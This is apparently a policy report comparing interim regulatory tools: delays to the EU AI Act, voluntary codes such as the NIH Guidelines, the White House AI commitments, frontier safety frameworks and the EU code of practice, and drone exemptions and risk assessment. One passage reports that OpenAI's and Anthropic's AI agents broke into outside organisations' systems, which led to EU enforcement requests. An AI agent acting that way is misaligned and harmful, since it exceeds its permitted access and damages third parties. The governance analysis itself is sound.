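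| Duty | First date | Later date | Delay | Limits in the meantime | Ended on time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU drone class marks | 1 July 2022 | 1 January 2024 | 18 months | Weight and distance from people | Yes, after two postponements |
| Remote ID, manufacturers | 16 September 2022 | 16 December 2022 | 3 months | None specific to the delay | Yes |
| Remote ID, pilots | 16 September 2023 | 16 March 2024 | 6 months | None specific to the delay | Yes |
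| AI Act, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | None specific to the delay | Not yet known |
| AI Act, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | None specific to the delay | Not yet known |

Discretionary enforcement is quicker than changing the law. The FAA announced its leniency only days before the deadline for drone pilots, while the EU needed eight months to postpone the AI Act's duties. But discretionary enforcement gives less certainty, because a pilot without Remote ID was still breaking the rule and depended on the FAA's judgement. It would also be harder to arrange for the AI Act, which authorities in 27 countries help to enforce.

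The drone delays ended on time partly because pilots could comply by buying marked drones and broadcast modules once manufacturers sold them, and regulators could check whether shops had any. AI companies are waiting for standards, which they must then turn into their own tests and procedures. The Commission also needs time to review each finished standard, and it took about three months from adoption to citation for EN 18286. If the remaining standards arrive in April 2027 and the Commission works at the same pace, they will have full legal effect in July, less than five months before the Annex III duties begin.

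### The arguments over delay

Industry groups argue that a company cannot comply with a requirement that nobody has specified. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the AI Act's dates linked to the standards, according to Niestadt. The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, but it did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have weighed those savings against the harm the duties might prevent.

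The argument for postponement is sound for accuracy and robustness, since a company could finish a system and then find that the system cannot pass a test in the standard. It is weaker for logs and documentation, which a company can start keeping by following the text of the Act. In November 2025, CMS was advising clients to work on data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing without waiting for the standards. Legislators could have postponed only the duties that depend on a missing test.

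In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the proposal's general aim but worried that people would go without the Act's protections while AI changed quickly. They suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply during the delay, but a rejected job applicant usually has to suspect discrimination before using them. The postponed duties would make the company selling a hiring system look for bias before the sale.

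Delay also barely changes what the duties require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only delayed its requirements. Consumer groups want stricter protection than Raposo, but they too gain nothing from the extra months unless somebody finishes the standards.

In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that when an official standard is missing, companies end up writing it for themselves. Suppose a government agency uses AI to detect benefit fraud and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier chooses a rate and records its reasons. When a wrongly accused person goes to court, that record may be the only detailed account of what the law required. In that case, the judge measures the system against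 the rate the agency or supplier chose.

Cofone's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. A published limit on errors might not have prevented the scandal, because harsh repayment rules also caused much of the harm, but it would have given critics something to measure the algorithm against. Cofone blames legislators, not the pace of technology, for leaving the substance of their laws to technical documents that nobody then wrote, partly because few people understand both the law and the engineering, and partly because companies on standards committees prefer loose requirements. A company that writes its own standard risks having a court reject it.

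This objection would apply most strongly if the duties began without standards, because companies would then have to certify their systems against the Act's general terms. The postponement delays that until December 2027, but it also gives companies longer to establish practices they can later defend as normal. If standards are still missing then, common specifications would answer Cofone's objection better than guidelines, because a company that departed from the specifications would have to show that its own method was at least as good. But the Commission cannot begin a formal draft until it concludes that the standards will not arrive within a reasonable period. If it accepts each new delivery date from the committee, it may reach that conclusion too late to have specifications ready.

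## Voluntary codes of practice

A voluntary code is a set of practices that companies or researchers choose to follow. A code can be written in months and revised without new legislation. Developers of frontier models have no harmonised standards to follow, but they can use a voluntary code to show they comply with the AI Act. Codes differ mainly in what happens to participants who break them.

### Three kinds of code

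Some codes have no legal consequence of their own. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment, and perhaps a case under general consumer law if it misled its customers. EU law on unfair commercial practices, for example, can treat a trader's claim to follow a code as misleading if the trader does not follow it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* credits this rule with helping to change European attitudes to self-regulation, which critics had often dismissed as an inadequate substitute for law.

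A funder or customer can also make a code a condition of a grant or contract. The code then binds only those who want the money.

Legislators can let companies prove that they comply with a law by following a voluntary code. The law still binds every company it covers, so a company that refuses to sign the code must comply in another way.

### Gene research and the NIH Guidelines

In 1974 molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA because nobody knew whether the results could be dangerous. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its Guidelines. NIH sorted experiments by estimated risk, matched them to four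 levels of laboratory containment and prohibited those it considered most hazardous.

The Guidelines bound institutions that received NIH money for such research. A company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them, although NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are located, made the Guidelines compulsory for all such research in the city.

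Researchers who broke the rules could lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted gene transfer in patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval, and lost federal grants as a result. NIH could also correct its rules quickly. It began to relax the containment requirements in 1978, as experience suggested it had overestimated the danger.

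Reporting worked much less well. By the 1990s the Guidelines also covered human trials, and researchers had to tell NIH immediately about any serious adverse event, such as a death or an unplanned hospital stay. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers in a University of Pennsylvania trial gave him a corrective gene carried by a modified adenovirus. NIH then asked researchers running other adenovirus trials to report all their serious adverse events. They sent in 691, of which they had reported only 39 as the Guidelines required.

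This count does not mean that gene therapy caused 652 hidden injuries. Many participants were already very ill, and the Guidelines covered events unrelated to the treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose rules had the force of law, asked for urgent reports only of unexpected events associated with the treatment. Some researchers may have thought that informing the FDA was enough. NIH brought its reporting rules closer to the FDA's in 2001.

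Even so, NIH did not discover the scale of the problem until a patient died. It could punish an institution by withholding money, but it had no routine way to find out when it should. The FDA, which had the legal power to stop a trial, suspended the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000.

### Safety self-assessments for automated driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tried a code with no penalty. In September 2017 it asked companies developing automated vehicles to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" covering 12 topics. These included the roads and weather in which a vehicle could operate, how it detected obstacles, handled system failures and recorded crash data, and how the company tested it. NHTSA told companies they did not have to submit anything or wait for its approval before testing.

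By November 2019, about 80 companies were testing automated vehicles in the United States, but only 16 had filed a voluntary self-assessment. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gave these figures when it presented its findings on the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test vehicle had hit Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber published its first self-assessment nearly eight months after the crash.

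The companies that did file chose how much to disclose. Waymo published the first assessment in October 2017, a 43-page account of its sensors, simulations, track tests and procedures for bringing a car to a safe stop. Other companies' assessments were much less detailed. The documents generally described a company's methods and design principles but included few test results or pass marks that readers could use to judge whether a vehicle was ready for public roads.

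The Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. Instead, in June 2021, NHTSA used its existing legal powers to order companies to report certain crashes. California already required a permit for testing, so its regulators could withdraw a company's permit.

### Promises by AI companies

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model) and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to help users identify AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits,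 study risks to society and use AI to address major social problems.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, which made the commitments an interim tool. The White House created no procedure for checking whether the companies kept them, and the companies did not have to report what they had done.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

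| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Ten other companies | 40.7% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with four. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores they describe fit only 17%.

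A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it did not disclose what it had done. The companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments, and publishing full security details would help thieves. Some commitments also did not fit every company. A firm that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights to protect, and a firm with no image or audio model automatically passed the indicators on labelling such content. The scores are best read as measuring what the public could verify 17 months after the first companies signed.

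The next promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, concerned the most dangerous capabilities. Companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to publish how they would keep their models below it. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. Twenty companies eventually signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a safety framework by late 2025.

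Some companies had begun writing frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. These frameworks usually consist of conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model.

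*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the commitments in 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because terms such as "severe" had no measurable meaning. Many frameworks left major decisions open with phrases such as "may consider". Several companies measured their risk against their competitors' risk, so if one lowered its safeguards, others could follow.

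The criteria behind these scores are demanding. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and based the criteria on a risk management framework that some of their own colleagues had proposed. Mature industries also had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore did not come from missing science. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises in later versions without clearly explaining why.

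### California and New York make the frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

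California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. In a post on preparing for AI risks, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this matters for voluntary commitments because ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, and breaking such a commitment is often legal.

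SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to pause development at a measurable threshold is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" pausing. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, although requiring them to explain changes makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed.

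New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

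One violation in California could cost a company with revenue just above $500 million at most about 0.2% of that revenue. Frontier developers with much larger revenues have more to fear from the publicity, and from having to explain under oath why they didn't follow their own document, than from the penalty.

### The legal role of the EU code

The EU, by contrast, passed the legal duties first and then had experts write a code to explain them. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes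 that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. The code was due under the AI Act by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late but just over three weeks before the duties it covers began. The standards for high-risk systems, which are also late, have already taken several times as long to draft.

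The European Commission's *Article 53* lets developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", and Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uses the same wording. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

The Act does not attach a presumption of conformity to codes of practice, although a CSET article on the code's safety chapter describes this as a benefit of signing. According to the code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can present its adherence as evidence, but the European Commission can still find that evidence insufficient. The Commission has promised signatories a simpler process and says it will concentrate on checking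 whether they follow the code, so they know in advance what officials will ask about.

Article 56 of the Act also lets the Commission adopt common rules for general-purpose models if the AI Office, its department for AI, finds the code inadequate. Unlike with the common specifications in Article 41, the Commission does not have to request a standard first. The Commission and the member states' representatives judged the code adequate in August 2025, so the Commission has not used this power.

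The original Article 56, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". Legislators removed that power in 2026, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy instead.

The code has no expiry date, but its role ends when a harmonised standard appears. The Commission has not yet requested one. The experts who led the safety chapter recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At the pace METR measured, AI capabilities would advance considerably between those reviews.

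### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter avoids this problem in part by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming particular tests. A developer has to adopt better tests as they appear, without waiting for a new edition of the code. But a developer and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art is.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It reassesses the framework at least every 12 months and records what it changed and why, which addresses the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, the signatory then takes each model through four steps before release.

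1. It identifies the risks, including some that the code specifies for every model, and writes scenarios of how they could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk. This includes testing the model, searching for unexpected behaviour and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with measurable tiers, usually defined by capability. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The company must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.
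4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again. Until the risk is acceptable, it must not proceed. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market.

The company reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must justify its decision to release the model, describe the circumstances in which that justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report every six months. At METR's rate, time horizons would roughly triple in that period, but the company must also update the report when a model's capabilities change materially.

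A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends a shorter version without delay. The code does not give officials time to study the report before release or require their approval. The company also sets its own risk tiers but must justify them.

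Outside evaluators provide a check on this discretion. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the requirement to use them as an answer to the complaint that companies assess their own models. A company can do without outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It must explain in its Model Report why an exception applied. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the second exception could become common unless governments and companies help to train more evaluators.

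After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules for responsible disclosure. Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from the day the company learns its model was involved.

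| Consequence of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply if the company has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. The company provides updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days after the case is resolved. If NIH had required similar follow-up reports, its staff might have noticed earlier that some trials were sending none.

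The chapter is less useful once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the duty to protect them then ends. A company may also skip the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. For these models, the decision before release matters most.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 first signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter probably did not apply to many of the signatories, which were small firms, since the experts who led its drafting expected only five to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk.

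Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Refusing does not exempt a company that offers its models in the EU from Articles 53 and 55, so the company must work out and defend its own way of complying.

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

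The AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models and want to report a developer. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission also announced a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. In 2025, the experts behind the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. In the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council asked for "adequate" staff and money but gave no number.

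In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had begun enforcement by requesting information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites the same Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By 4 December, both companies were expected to face EU investigations, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic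 και OpenAI* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

### Do voluntary codes change anything?

Sceptics argue that companies commit only to what they already intend to do. The White House commitments offer some support for this view. Every company met the indicator that helped it sell its products, while only two met the one on giving the government confidential information. The companies that scored best were also the main frontier developers, several of which were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' business practices probably fitted the commitments better from the start.

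Wang and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that a code can make matters worse by giving the impression that somebody has dealt with a problem. NHTSA's self-assessments show how this could happen. A member of the public who read the 16 documents would have learned nothing about the other 60 or so companies testing on the same roads.

Voluntary codes nevertheless have modest effects. California's legislators could require companies to publish safety frameworks partly because companies had already shown, by publishing their own, that they could write them. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' promises and notice when a company weakens its own.

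The difference between the codes lies mostly in who can check on participants and what can happen to those who do not comply.

| Code | Who checks | Possible consequence of a breach | What ends the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH and committees at each institution | Loss of NIH funding | No fixed end |
| NHTSA self-assessments | Nobody, beyond interested readers | None specific to the code | No fixed end |
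| White House commitments | Outside researchers, from public evidence | Damage to reputation | Regulation of the same issues |
| EU code | The AI Office | Action under the AI Act, including fines | A harmonised standard |

The penalty in the NIH Guidelines was not enough on its own, because NIH did not check whether reports were arriving. The EU code avoids that weakness on paper, since the AI Office receives each signatory's framework and Model Reports and can ask for more, as it did in October. The office's legal powers, rather than the code, let it insist on an answer. Without the code, though, officials and companies would first have had to argue about what a proper risk assessment contains.

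It is harder to tell whether the code makes models safer. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that refused to sign, or the same companies before and after they signed. Outsiders cannot make either comparison well, because companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where necessary. *Article 56* requires the Commission to monitor whether the code is achieving its objectives. The Commission could publish how many signatories reported on time, used outside evaluators or relied on an exception, without revealing trade secrets. NIH produced a similar count for gene therapy only after Gelsinger's death.

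## Case-by-case exemptions: how drones flew before the rules

A voluntary code cannot permit what the law forbids. For that, a company needs an exemption or a waiver, which lets a named applicant depart from an existing rule on stated conditions. In American aviation, an exemption usually releases an applicant from a rule that has no provision for their case, while a waiver follows a procedure written into the rule itself. Both depend on a prohibition, since operators accept the conditions only because they could not otherwise fly.

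### Why commercial drones needed permission

The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which introduced the first general rules for commercial drones, explains why companies had previously needed exemptions. US law defines an aircraft broadly enough to include a small camera drone, and anyone who flies a civil aircraft must register it, obtain an airworthiness certificate for it and hold a pilot certificate. But the FAA had designed its certification process for aircraft with people on board. A pilot flying for hire needed at least 250 hours of flight time, mostly spent learning skills of little use for flying a drone.

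Another rule made compliance impossible, not just expensive. Since 1968 the FAA had required pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and it interpreted this as requiring a view from inside the aircraft, which a drone pilot on the ground could not have.

It was unclear whether these laws covered drones. In March 2014 an administrative judge dismissed a $10,000 fine against Raphael Pirker, who had filmed the University of Virginia with a small drone, finding no enforceable rule for model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board overturned that decision in November and confirmed that a drone is an aircraft. If the judge's view had prevailed, companies would have had little reason to apply for exemptions or accept their conditions.

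### What Section 333 allowed

In February 2012 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to decide whether some drones could fly safely before the FAA finished its general rules. Under Section 333 of that year's FAA Modernization and Reform Act, the Secretary had to consider the drone's size, weight, speed and capabilities, how near it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether it would stay within sight. If the Secretary found that a flight would not endanger the public or other aircraft or threaten national security, the Secretary could waive the requirement for an airworthiness certificate. Section 333 did not allow the same for pilot certificates or registration.

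*The Drone Exemptions Database*, from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, calls the exemptions a "stopgap measure". Applicants had to specify which drone they would use and how they would fly it. They also had to list the rules they wanted to be exempted from, explain why the flights would benefit the public and show that safety would not suffer.

The FAA granted the first six exemptions to film and television production companies on 25 September 2014. Their pilots had to hold at least a private pilot certificate, keep the drone in sight, inspect it before each flight and fly it only within a closed set. They could not fly at night, and they had to report accidents.

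Other businesses soon asked for similar permissions to photograph houses, inspect power lines and survey crops. By 4 August 2015 the FAA had granted 1,008 exemptions, according to the agency's announcement in AviationPros' *It’s (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333* (2015). The FAA's complete list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, has 5,541 entries. Congress repealed Section 333 in 2018 and replaced it with a similar power, Section 44807.

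The FAA could grant thousands of exemptions quickly because it did not write each one from scratch. When a new request resembled one it had already granted, it reused the earlier reasoning. In March 2015 it gave all exemption holders a standing authorization to fly below 200 feet (about 60 metres) if they kept away from airports, and a year later it raised the limit to 400 feet. It could also change a condition for all holders at once. *Registration of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operated Under Exemptions* (2016), for example, let existing holders register their drones online.

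### How the conditions became a rule

By 2016 the FAA was granting exemptions individually, but their terms were nearly uniform. The agency had proposed a general rule in February 2015 and received more than 4,600 comments on it. The final version, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. The law firm Cooley, in *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016), observed that the rule allowed little more freedom in the air than the exemptions had.

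| Condition | Usual exemption by 2016 | Part 107 in August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds (25 kg) | Under 55 pounds |
| Height | 400 feet | 400 feet, or within 400 feet of a structure |
| Line of sight | Required, with a second person as observer | Required, observer optional |
| Time of day | Daylight | Daylight, or twilight with lights |
| Uninvolved people | Normally 500 feet away | Not beneath the drone unless under cover |
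| Pilot | Certificate for crewed aircraft | New drone certificate with a written test |
| Duration | Usually two years | No end date |

Repeated exemptions turned into a rule in five steps, which later happened again with night flights.

1. A company asks to do something that a rule forbids, and the regulator sets conditions for that company.
2. Similar companies apply, and the regulator gives them the same conditions.
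3. The regulator treats those conditions as a template and shortens its review.
4. It proposes them as a general rule, consults the public, and drops or changes the ones it considers unnecessary.
5. Companies that want to go beyond the new rule apply for individual permission, and the process begins again.

The largest change at the fourth step was a new pilot certificate for drones, which cost about $150 to obtain. The FAA had concluded that learning to fly a crewed aircraft was expensive and did not teach applicants what to do when a drone loses its radio link. It could not have made this change through exemptions, because Section 333 left the law on pilot certificates in place.

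The FAA's reasoning was plausible, but the flights under the exemptions had not tested it. Their pilots all held crewed-aircraft certificates, so the safety record could not show how people with less training would perform.

Some commenters thought the FAA was moving too fast. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations objected to accepting a lower level of safety "in the name of expedience" and wanted one framework that would also suit drones as large as airliners. Amazon and several farm bureaus complained instead that companies would have to wait for another rule before they could fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA replied that delaying the safest flights until it had solved the problems of the riskiest would benefit nobody, and that the first flights would supply data for later rules. It added a waiver procedure for companies that could not wait.

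### Waivers and delivery flights

Under Part 107, an applicant can ask the FAA to waive most of the operating limits, including those on flying at night, over people or beyond the operator's sight. The applicant describes the flight and submits evidence that it would be safe. The FAA expects much more evidence for a flight over a crowded city than for one over empty land. The agency called waivers a "bridging mechanism" for technology that arrives before the next rule.

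Commenters asked for broader permission, and the drone manufacturer DJI suggested that inspectors routinely grant it to every operator who met certain standards. The FAA answered that integrating whole categories of drones or flights would require a formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and time for public comment. An agency can therefore grant the same permission quickly to a thousand individual applicants, but it needs much longer to make that permission available to everyone.

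Another company, NetMoby, warned that the FAA would be "immediately overwhelmed" unless it set specific criteria for waivers in advance. The FAA declined because strict criteria might exclude safety technology that did not yet exist. This kept the procedure flexible, but applicants had to guess what evidence would be enough.

Most of the early waivers were for night flights. In 2021 the FAA amended Part 107 to allow night flights without a waiver if the drone had suitable lights and the pilot had suitable training.

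Flights beyond the pilot's sight have taken much longer. An inspection company can request a waiver for them, but Part 107 does not allow waivers for carrying other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies such as Wing, Zipline and Amazon instead had to combine exemptions under Section 44807 with an air carrier's certificate. In August 2026 companies still needed individual waivers to fly beyond sight under Part 107, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. CSIS notes that an area needing inspection after a disaster may stretch for dozens of miles. That same month the FAA was adding up to eight participants to its trial programme for flights beyond sight, AirPro News reported in *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

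### The unfinished rule for flights beyond sight

The FAA proposed a general rule for these flights, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish it by 1 February 2026, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent a final text to the White House office that reviews regulations, but the text was not public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress.

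The proposal keeps some familiar conditions. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet, take off from sites with controlled access and fly within boundaries approved by the FAA, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Companies would still need the FAA's permission to operate.

Other conditions would change because they do not suit an automated fleet. Technology would keep aircraft apart, replacing the pilot's visual watch. The company would be responsible for its flights through designated supervisors, who would not need a pilot certificate. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of putting each design through traditional certification. Part 108 would therefore depend on those standards being ready, as the Remote ID rule did.

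The main dispute is about which aircraft must give way. Under Part 107, the drone always yields, but under the proposal a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position electronically would often have to yield to the drone. Ryan lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

A drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but to detect one that doesn't, it needs cameras, radar or microphones, which add weight and cost. Many older light aircraft may legally fly without a transmitter, and their pilots would struggle to spot a small drone in time to avoid it. As Ryan also reports, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association asked the FAA in October 2025 to keep the existing rules and require drones to detect all aircraft. The FAA reopened its consultation on this question in January 2026.

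Earlier permissions offer limited help with that decision. They can show how well drones detect and avoid other aircraft, but not how reliably private pilots would give way to drones. Those pilots already had to watch for other aircraft, but the drone had to yield. The FAA is writing this provision without first having tried it as an exemption condition.

### Europe's calculation of risk

European authorities also grant individual permissions, but they use a published method to decide how much evidence to demand. The EU requires no permission for the safest drone flights and full certification for the most dangerous, such as those carrying passengers. For flights in between, the operator applies to a national authority, normally with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

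JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, developed the method with help from drone companies. It released the first public version in 2017 and the current one, version 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 through its aviation safety agency EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

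SORA starts from a target of fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours and, in uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours. JARUS chose these rates so that drones would be no more dangerous to other people than crewed aircraft.

Suppose a company wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The drone is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The company follows ten steps.

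1. It describes the drone, the route and the area in which a failing drone could come down.
2. It looks up the ground risk, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the population below. For this flight, the table gives 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. It subtracts points for safeguards. Most people in the suburb are indoors and the drone could not break through a roof, which is worth one point. A parachute with adequate evidence behind it is worth another. The ground risk falls to 4. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, so together the two safeguards reduce it about a hundredfold.
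4. It classifies the air risk from *a*, where the drone should almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*, where it often could. Assume that this route is in class *b*.
5. It can argue for a lower class, for example by restricting the hours of flight. Here it does not.
6. It plans how to avoid other aircraft. Class *b* requires only a basic system for detecting them, and at low height the drone can usually avoid a collision by descending quickly.
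7. It combines ground risk 4 with air risk *b* in another table, which gives an assurance level of III out of VI.
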